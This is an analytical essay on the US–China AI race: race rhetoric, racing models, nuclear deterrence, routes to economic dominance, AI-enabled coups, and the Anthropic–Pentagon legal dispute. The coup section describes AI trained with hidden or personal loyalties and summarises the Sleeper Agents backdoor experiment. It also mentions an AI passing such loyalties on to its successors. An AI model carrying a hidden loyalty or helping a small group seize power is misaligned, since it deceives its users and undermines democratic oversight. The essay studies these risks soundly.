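The tactic of citing Chinese competition to oppose regulation predates today's models. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Capelouto (2026), *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, reports that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

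Abiri argues that giving up regulation makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules slow companies down a good deal, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. He doubts all three. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a lead of a few months gained by skipping safety tests might soon disappear. He cites research finding that environmental rules generally had little effect on companies' competitiveness. He also thinks that AI without oversight would make cyberattacks and biological weapons available to more people, which would leave every country less safe.

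His point about lasting leads is strongest for models, although the gap in compute has lasted much longer. The comparison with environmental rules is weaker, because a few months' delay matters more in AI than in most industries. Still, how much a rule delays companies depends on its details. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes a June 2026 order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. If the American lead is six months, the assessment would take up at most a sixth of it, and probably less, because a company can keep doing research while it waits to release a model.

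That order also shows that talk of a race doesn't always defeat regulation. Chip controls are regulation too, and the Biden administration justified them by the need to stay ahead of China. Under Trump, officials cited the race as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible. If the race can be used to justify both withholding chips and selling them, politicians may often choose the policy first and then cite China to justify it.

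In September 2026, AI company leaders called for pacing. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China. He blamed warnings about the technology on unnamed "negative forces", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. Companies had spent years telling Washington that it must not lose to China, and now the president was using that argument against some of them. This makes it hard to believe that the race argument survives only because it suits the industry, but it supports critics' fear that the argument can be difficult to take back.

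### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

A simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why rivals' attitudes could matter. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

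A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view of an American who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can let it win and expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth just under *s* − Δ to it. It has no reason to overtake as long as

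*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The percentages show how a leader with the same ability and head start could behave much more recklessly in a more hostile race, but they aren't estimates of any real danger.

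The formula also gives some support to people who want a long American lead, because doubling the lead helps as much as halving the enmity. But one policy may affect both. If chip controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67. If the same controls raised enmity to 1, safety would fall to 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in the step above, the leader skimps on safety because the second team would hate to see it win. If an American team were ahead, its safety would therefore depend partly on how much Beijing minded a safe American victory. Speeches about American dominance seem more likely to affect that than speeches about how terrible Chinese AI would be.

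In the model, knowing teams' capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. For two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 0.5, with enmity *e* = 1, the average chance of disaster is 75 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 83 per cent if everyone knows them all. Halving the enmity lowers those figures to 50 and 67 per cent. This is a problem for proposals to have rivals inspect each other's laboratories, although inspectors would normally be checking an agreement to hold back, which the model doesn't include.

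The paper also assumes that the first powerful AI transforms everything, but Arbel and Tokson deny that the race has such a finish line. The paper suggests lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, but because it takes the level of enmity as given, its equations can't show whether talk of a race raises enmity.

### Whether words can start a race

Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. American officials announce that they are racing China and spend more on AI. Chinese officials see a threat and spend more too, and the Americans take this as proof that they were right. This is a version of the security dilemma that starts with what officials say.

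In the trust dilemma, a small loss of trust might be enough to start a race. With the payoffs used at the beginning, a state will hold back only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. If American speeches lowered Chinese officials' estimate of that chance from 70 per cent to 60, that alone would make China race.

The published evidence that this happens is thin. Arbel and Tokson rely mainly on the theory of the security dilemma. Transformer offers quotations, a history of lobbying and one good anecdote. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the White House released its plan to win the race. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is how the critics expect the harm to happen, but it is one person's remark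 and doesn't show whether Chinese policy changed.

Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, argue that the arms race metaphor misrepresents how AI develops, and they prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race". They address which description fits better but don't measure how either one affects policy.

A survey experiment could help test whether race talk weakens regulation at home. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about AI either as a race with China or as a shared problem, then compare the two groups' support for safety rules. The experiment would be much less useful for studying race talk's effect on Beijing, where a few officials with access to intelligence make the decisions and don't usually take part in experiments.

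History offers rough evidence against the critics. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, so by the spring of 2026 Chinese officials had been hearing about them for nearly nine years. If China still had not made superintelligence a national goal, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues maintain, the talk had not yet had the effect they fear. They could reply that the danger has grown since American leaders began to talk about superintelligence and dominance. They could also argue that the cautious line in China's new Five-Year Plan may be an early sign of a response to that talk, though it could equally be a response to better AI models.

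### The reply that the rivalry came first

Supporters of a lead answer that people talk about a race because there is one. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* quotes Representative John Moolenaar telling a hearing that China is so desperate for American chips because AI is already changing war, government and business. At the same hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator said, "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher." The historian Niall Ferguson, who has no obvious interest in chip sales, also sees a real and barely controlled race between the two superpowers, and another between a handful of companies (Ferguson 2026).

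The order of events partly supports them. American alarm in 2017 followed a Chinese government plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged at the time that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, citing China's ambitions as an example. Even China's interest in AI safety can be competitive. Wong (2026) points out in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country can strengthen its own position in a technology by setting the standards for it.

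But this evidence is mostly about economic strength, military power and influence. Moolenaar's explanation for China's interest in chips does not depend on Chinese leaders having any interest in superintelligence. Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call some rivalry inevitable. All three reject the stronger claim that the first country to reach some level of AI will rule the world. That claim provides the main reason to skip safety tests or consider a preventive attack, and the evidence that China accepts it is much weaker than the evidence that China wants to compete.

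Politicians can also exaggerate a real rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, the historian Lawrence Freedman's essay in the Cambridge anthology shows how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real strategic needs do.

If the critics are right, American leaders would lose very little by no longer promising dominance. They wouldn't have to give up chips, inspections or military research, and they might make it easier for Chinese officials who want safety rules to argue for them. But Beijing also watches what Washington does. In November 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry complained about the new chip rule itself, and more tactful language would not have changed which data centres needed a licence.

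## Can a lead in AI become lasting dominance over other states?

How much a country should risk to win an AI race depends on what winning would give it. Aschenbrenner expected a lead of a year or two in superintelligence to be militarily decisive, while Arbel and Tokson expect whoever is behind to catch up. For a lead to become lasting dominance, the leader would have to disarm its rivals, outgrow them, or make them depend on technology it could take away. Each of these takes time, which rivals can use to copy, steal and adapt.

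### Disarming a nuclear rival

A country with nuclear weapons can be very weak in other ways and still be too dangerous to invade. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. It no longer needs one, and American superiority hasn't stopped its weapons programme. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which depend on strength and skill, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war.

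To dominate China or Russia, a state leading in AI would have to remove that country's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways it might try. It could destroy all the weapons before launch, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

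Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, from magnetic sensors that react to a steel hull, and from satellite radar that picks up the wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also discusses satellite lasers, which might detect a submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it.

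Specialists disagree about how far new sensors and AI could expose submarines. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warned that future sensors might make submarines impossible to hide. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, would improve detection. That improvement would be gradual, and Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

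China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks. An attacker that knew roughly where a truck was could bombard the whole area with nuclear weapons, and would need far fewer of them if AI narrowed the search. Many of the defences are simple, such as driving at night or under cloud, covering roads with netting and sending out decoys. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier research underestimated how well these missiles could survive because it assumed that crews would operate them badly. But Pimpale says the trucks disperse when a country is on high alert, so a surprise attack in peacetime might catch more of them at their bases.

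Cyberattacks on command systems are harder to judge because governments keep both the systems and their flaws secret. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Even cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander is to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy also points out that an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a rival that discovered it might think a nuclear attack had begun.

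An attacker would need extraordinary confidence in all of this. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the chances were independent, an attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets to be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one breakthrough might expose every submarine, or one decoy might fool every sensor. But nobody could rehearse the attack at full scale, so a leader would have to trust such a figure without having seen it tested.

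### Whether AI could make missile defence affordable

Missile defence could make up for some failures in a first strike, though it would have to be very good. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a system that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let two through on average.

Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks cost has been the main obstacle to a missile shield, and that AI could remove it. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the shield. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country by the mid-2030s. He then imagines interceptors at $100,000 each, which would make the shield the better investment.

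That example works only if interceptors become a hundred times cheaper. If they became ten times cheaper, each would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the other side could still add decoys for much less.

Even the tenfold fall looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence, which comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Direct production costs made up 31 per cent of spending at one and 51 per cent at the other, and the rest went on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, production would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale believes that much of it could, and gives the example of a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing. A star tracker can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may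 cost only a few thousand, because the makers sell few of them and have to recover design and testing costs. But a country that ordered tens of thousands of interceptors would already be spreading its design costs over many units, so AI would save less on each one.

The United States is already working on space-based interceptors as part of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence programme. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) reports estimates that such a system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The government would then have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit. Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

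Fearon adds that even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. A country could smuggle small devices into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

### If science speeds up

Most of these assessments assume that both sides will have time to respond to each other. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Pruet et al., 2025) questions this, warning that if AI greatly sped up science, a country might not be able to replace systems such as missile submarines as fast as a rival found ways to defeat them. Construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century.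 In the paper's hypothetical example, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at today's pace, and the last of the twelve submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

In that world, Sanchez's forecast would be much less reassuring, because decades of research might take only a few years. But the attacker would still have to turn its discoveries into equipment. Fearon stresses that even a brilliant idea for a weapon needs factories, trained people and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. A network of sensors across the oceans would take time to build, and rivals could see and sabotage parts of it. Meanwhile, the defender could try cheap measures that don't require a new submarine. For example, Fearon passes on a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, countries could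 keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where enemy ships couldn't hunt them.

Fearon makes a large exception for AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. He has no defence to offer against it, although he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be far from anyone's biggest problem. Without such AI, a successful disarming strike seems unlikely even for a country several years ahead, and today's lead is only a few months.

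A state could still do something dangerous because it feared such a strike. Fearon expects countries to respond to better AI by building more weapons and changing how they control them, which brings its own risks. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation if they are confident they could retaliate. An American effort to find every Chinese missile could therefore push Beijing towards automation years before the effort came close to working.

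Nuclear deterrence also protects only some countries. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest either rely on an ally's promise to use them or have no such protection. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. A country could therefore gain a great deal of power over most of the world without being able to disarm China or the United States.

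### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a country might become dominant without attacking anyone. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same.

Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. Growth would get faster as the economy got larger. In his simplified model, the growth rate is proportional to output, which gives

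*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets how strongly growth depends on size. The table uses *k* = 0.02 for two countries that differ only in starting output.

| | Larger country | Smaller country |
|---|---|---|
| **Output at the start** | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Growth rate at the start** | 3% a year | 2% a year |
| **Output after 30 years** | 15 | 2.5 |
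| **Growth rate after 30 years** | 30% a year | 5% a year |

The larger country starts with 1.5 times the output of the smaller one and ends with six times as much. Just over three years later, the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so the model can describe only a period before the economy reaches physical limits.

Davidson then considers the effect of trade. The United States has about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded freely with each other, their combined economy would be three times as large and would outgrow America's. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America to about 70 per cent. The United States and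 its allies together already have more than half.

A country that wanted to leave its trading partners behind would also have to manage without them. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks the leading country might accept that if it could grow fast enough to recover the loss quickly, or might threaten a break to get better terms.

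Davidson is much less sure how to answer the objection that followers can copy the leader. A leader has to invent technologies, while followers can take them apart, steal them, or train their own AI on the outputs of the leader's AI. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. He doubts that a country with competing companies and liberal values would do so, unless a small group had seized power or the United States and its allies were united against authoritarian rivals.

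He concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know if any country will make that effort, and calls the essay speculative. He adds that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

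He also leaves out how other countries might respond with force. Fearon's argument about North Korea applies here too, because even a country with 99 per cent of world output might not be able to dictate to a nuclear power. But it could afford sensors and interceptors on a scale no other country could match. Economic dominance might therefore matter most as a slow way of achieving military dominance.

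### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an economic lead would fade and when it would grow. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until rivals cannot catch up. Sytsma models a leading bloc and a following bloc, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much hardware they have to run it. Some versions of the model also track a gap in other capital.

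These gaps affect one another. Better AI is more useful, so people use it more. Wider use provides experience and data that improve the AI, and it brings in income that pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use. Meanwhile, copying and catch-up investment tend to close the gaps.

The simplest version assumes that hardware is plentiful and that investment adjusts quickly. Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use, both in logarithms, so that zero means the blocs are equal. Once the leader's head start is over,

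change in *x* per year = *βz* − *ax*

change in *z* per year = *ρx* − *bz*.

The terms *a* and *b* are the rates at which the gaps close by themselves. *β* measures how much wider use improves the AI, and *ρ* how much better AI increases its use. (Sytsma writes *a* and *b* as λ terms with the opposite sign.) A lead fades if

*a* + *b* > 0 and *ab* > *βρ*.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2, so *ab* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the gaps eventually halve about every seven years. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps eventually double about every seven years. In the second case, the lead grows because use improves the AI and better AI is used more, even though AI quality doesn't directly increase itself.

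If *a* is negative, the leader uses its AI to help build better AI faster than rivals can copy it. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion. The second condition then fails whatever the other values are, so the lead grows.

A shortage of chips or electricity limits how widely the leader can use its AI. But the leader has more income to spend on expanding supply, so the shortage can end up holding back the follower more.

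### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| The lead tends to fade | 21% |
| The lead tends to grow, but the income gap stays below 100-fold | 28% |
| The income gap reaches 100-fold | 51% |

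In the middle group, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. A longer head start barely affected whether a lead tended to fade, but it made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the share that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46 per cent after a three-month head start to 62 per cent after two years.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of the cases with a 100-fold gap. Another 80 cases came mainly from leaders reinvesting their income in hardware, and two from the feedback between use and quality.

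The 51 per cent figure depends on the ranges Sytsma chose. The technology gap's own growth rate is drawn from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so an intelligence explosion is built into about 62.5 per cent of the draws. Roughly 78 per cent of those draws reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the others. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10 per cent chance and accepted the model's other assumptions would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 per cent.

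The top of that range also depends on Sytsma's guess that a quarter of the leader's gain in software speed would remain after rivals had copied what they could. If only a tenth remained, the top would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Full-stack denial slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. Ecosystem containment limits how widely the leader can spread its AI, for example by keeping it out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have appeared.

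| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak denial** | 3% | 30% |
| **Medium denial** | 6% | 68% |
| **Strong denial** | 12% | 93% |
| **Strong containment** | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped the follower. In simulations with an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the follower started soon enough. The figures without an explosion are rough because they come from only about 80 simulations.

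In practice, the leading country also has the best tools for denying its rival key inputs. The United States can restrict China's supply of advanced chips. China dominates rare-earth processing but has no comparable hold over American chip supplies. A follower that discovered it was in one of the dangerous cases might have few ways to respond short of sabotage.

The model assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and that its owners can rely on and control it. An appendix relaxes the assumption of complete replacement and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though its size and timing may differ. The model leaves out war, alliances and most trade. It also keeps its rates constant. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, a gap that would otherwise grow without end might level off at a very large size. The model helps show which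 feedbacks matter, but it can't be used to estimate how likely dominance is.

### Cutting off allies and customers

A country could also gain power over others by supplying the AI they rely on. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question how much a country's growth and military strength will depend on the compute it has available for running AI. If they depend on it heavily, a foreign supplier could do serious harm by threatening to leave.

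How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on what the customer has bought. A company that runs its model in its own data centres can close a foreign ministry's account in minutes. If the ministry has downloaded the model's weights, it can keep using them but won't get the next version. Installed chips work for years, so a ban on new ones takes longer to hurt.

Earlier cut-offs of other technologies suggest what might happen. In March 2025 the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended its access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme. Washington restored both within days, after Ukraine accepted a proposed 30-day ceasefire. The United States had also paused military aid, so the effect of losing the intelligence and images alone is unknown. In 2020 new American rules stopped the Taiwanese company TSMC from making advanced chips for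 Huawei. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter the next year, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

A supplier's power also depends on how good the alternatives are. If the best downloadable Chinese models are about four months behind American ones, as Mozilla estimated, a country that lost access to American models could switch and lose fairly little. Chips would be much harder to replace, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. For now, the United States therefore gets more leverage from chips than from models.

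Some of its customers also have leverage. American companies depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and on ASML's machines from the Netherlands. Cutting off one ally would also show the others why they need a second supplier. The threat of a cutoff is most useful against a country that has nothing the supplier needs and nowhere else to go. That describes many poorer countries better than it does China or the European Union.

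### How fast followers catch up

A country would have to stay ahead for years to turn a lead into dominance by any of these routes. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and Chinese AI models are now four to nine months behind American ones. Unless something changes, followers will have similar AI long before a leader could finish a worldwide network of submarine sensors or grow to half of world output.

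An intelligence explosion might change that even if followers copied as quickly as they do now. If research ran ten times as fast, a follower six months behind would trail by as much progress as now takes five years. The delay might also grow if the leader stopped selling access to its best models and used them only for its own research.

But theft would also become more valuable. A spy who copied the weights of the leader's newest model could in a day erase a lead worth five years of progress. Davidson thinks spies and hackers would be hard to stop, and American companies have not had to protect their models from a foreign government that believed its survival was at stake. Spies can't steal data centres, though, so if China had one-seventh of America's compute, it could run only about one-seventh as many copies of a stolen model to do research, and the United States might pull ahead again.

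A state that is behind in AI doesn't have to catch up to avoid domination. China would need to hide enough of its nuclear weapons, which it can do partly by using decoys and moving them on trucks, and it would need enough capable AI to find the worst flaws in its own networks. Staying close economically would be harder, because Davidson argues that a moderate gap can grow into a very large one.

The leader also has to choose between making others depend on its technology and withholding it. Davidson expects American companies to compete to sell AI to foreign factories, because most of the factories, machines and workers that AI needs are outside the United States. American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Germany would then depend on American AI, but it would also have the robots and know how to make more.

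## Does security AI concentrate power inside the leading state?

Even if a country could turn a lead in AI into dominance over others, its own citizens might not share in the gain. AI could free their rulers from depending on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders.

### People who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and some commanders didn't carry out orders to drag lawmakers from the building. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 to lift martial law, less than three hours after Yoon declared it.

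A single refusal is rarely enough to stop an order. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership imprisoned him and found other officers to lead them.

Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, each 90 per cent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

If perfectly obedient AI takes over 15 of the jobs, only five people have to agree, and the chance that they all do rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their choices aren't independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still gives fewer officers a chance to stop it.

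Governments also need citizens to work and pay taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic, perhaps because a government funded by oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers. A government funded by data centres might behave the same way. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries over a longer period, disputed in 2011 that oil makes states less democratic, so the comparison is only suggestive.

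### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Forethought, which published the report, considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects most likely to attempt such a coup, and thinks they could succeed even in an established democracy.

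The first risk is AI that is loyal to particular leaders. A soldier may swear an oath to a constitution and take it seriously, but an AI system has only the loyalties its makers train into it. A president who wanted military AI to obey him personally might not have to hide it, because armies expect their equipment to carry out commands.

The second is a hidden loyalty, which somebody with access to a model's training could build in without telling its users. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be more complicated than a reaction to a date, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that ordinary testing would find it. An AI that helped build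 its successors might also pass the loyalty on to them.

The third is exclusive access. A few officials or executives could use the strongest systems to plan, persuade and develop weapons while everyone else, including the people meant to oversee them, had only weaker ones.

Nobody has staged such a coup, and the argument is largely about AI that doesn't exist yet. Armies will probably need people to fuel, repair and guard their machines for a long time. Power could also shift gradually, without a coup, if legislators and voters came to depend on AI run by the people they are supposed to check.

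The three risks also come from different people. A head of state is best placed to demand that AI systems be openly loyal to him or her, while a company's staff are best placed to build in a hidden loyalty. Moving control of military AI from companies to the president would therefore reduce the risk of hidden loyalties but increase the risk of open ones.

### Secrecy and emergency powers

Yoon said he was protecting South Korea from North Korean communists. Leaders often defend emergency powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, and the claim is hard to check when the evidence is secret.

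In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government said releasing it would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described a badly maintained aircraft and contained little that looked secret.

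American courts have sometimes resisted. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. That seizure was public, but judges and legislators can't object to a use of AI they haven't heard about. Biddle reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

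Some of this secrecy is necessary, because details of how a targeting system works would help China defeat it. But rivalry with China can also be used to justify hiding almost anything about a general model, and acting before anyone has reviewed it.

### What Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the most public test so far of who controls military AI. Judge Rita Lin recounts its history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

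American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

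Amodei objected to autonomous attacks because he thought Claude couldn't yet carry them out reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. His objection to surveillance was that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Better technology might remove the first objection, but it would strengthen the second.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's case was mainly about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever have a veto over it. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin saw a contradiction in these threats, because one implied that Anthropic was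 a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That same day, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

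### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws, as Parloff explained on the legal site Lawfare. Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company in August. In September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
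|---|---|---|
| **Legal test** | Risk of sabotage by "an adversary" | Risk of sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| **Security risk** | No sound basis for expecting sabotage | Ample support for finding a risk |
| **Reason for the government's action** | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| **Fair procedure** | No | Yes |

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the disagreement, since an American company fits the second description more easily. The judges also read the evidence differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

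Judge Lin had examined similar incidents and found them much less significant. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention got refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it.

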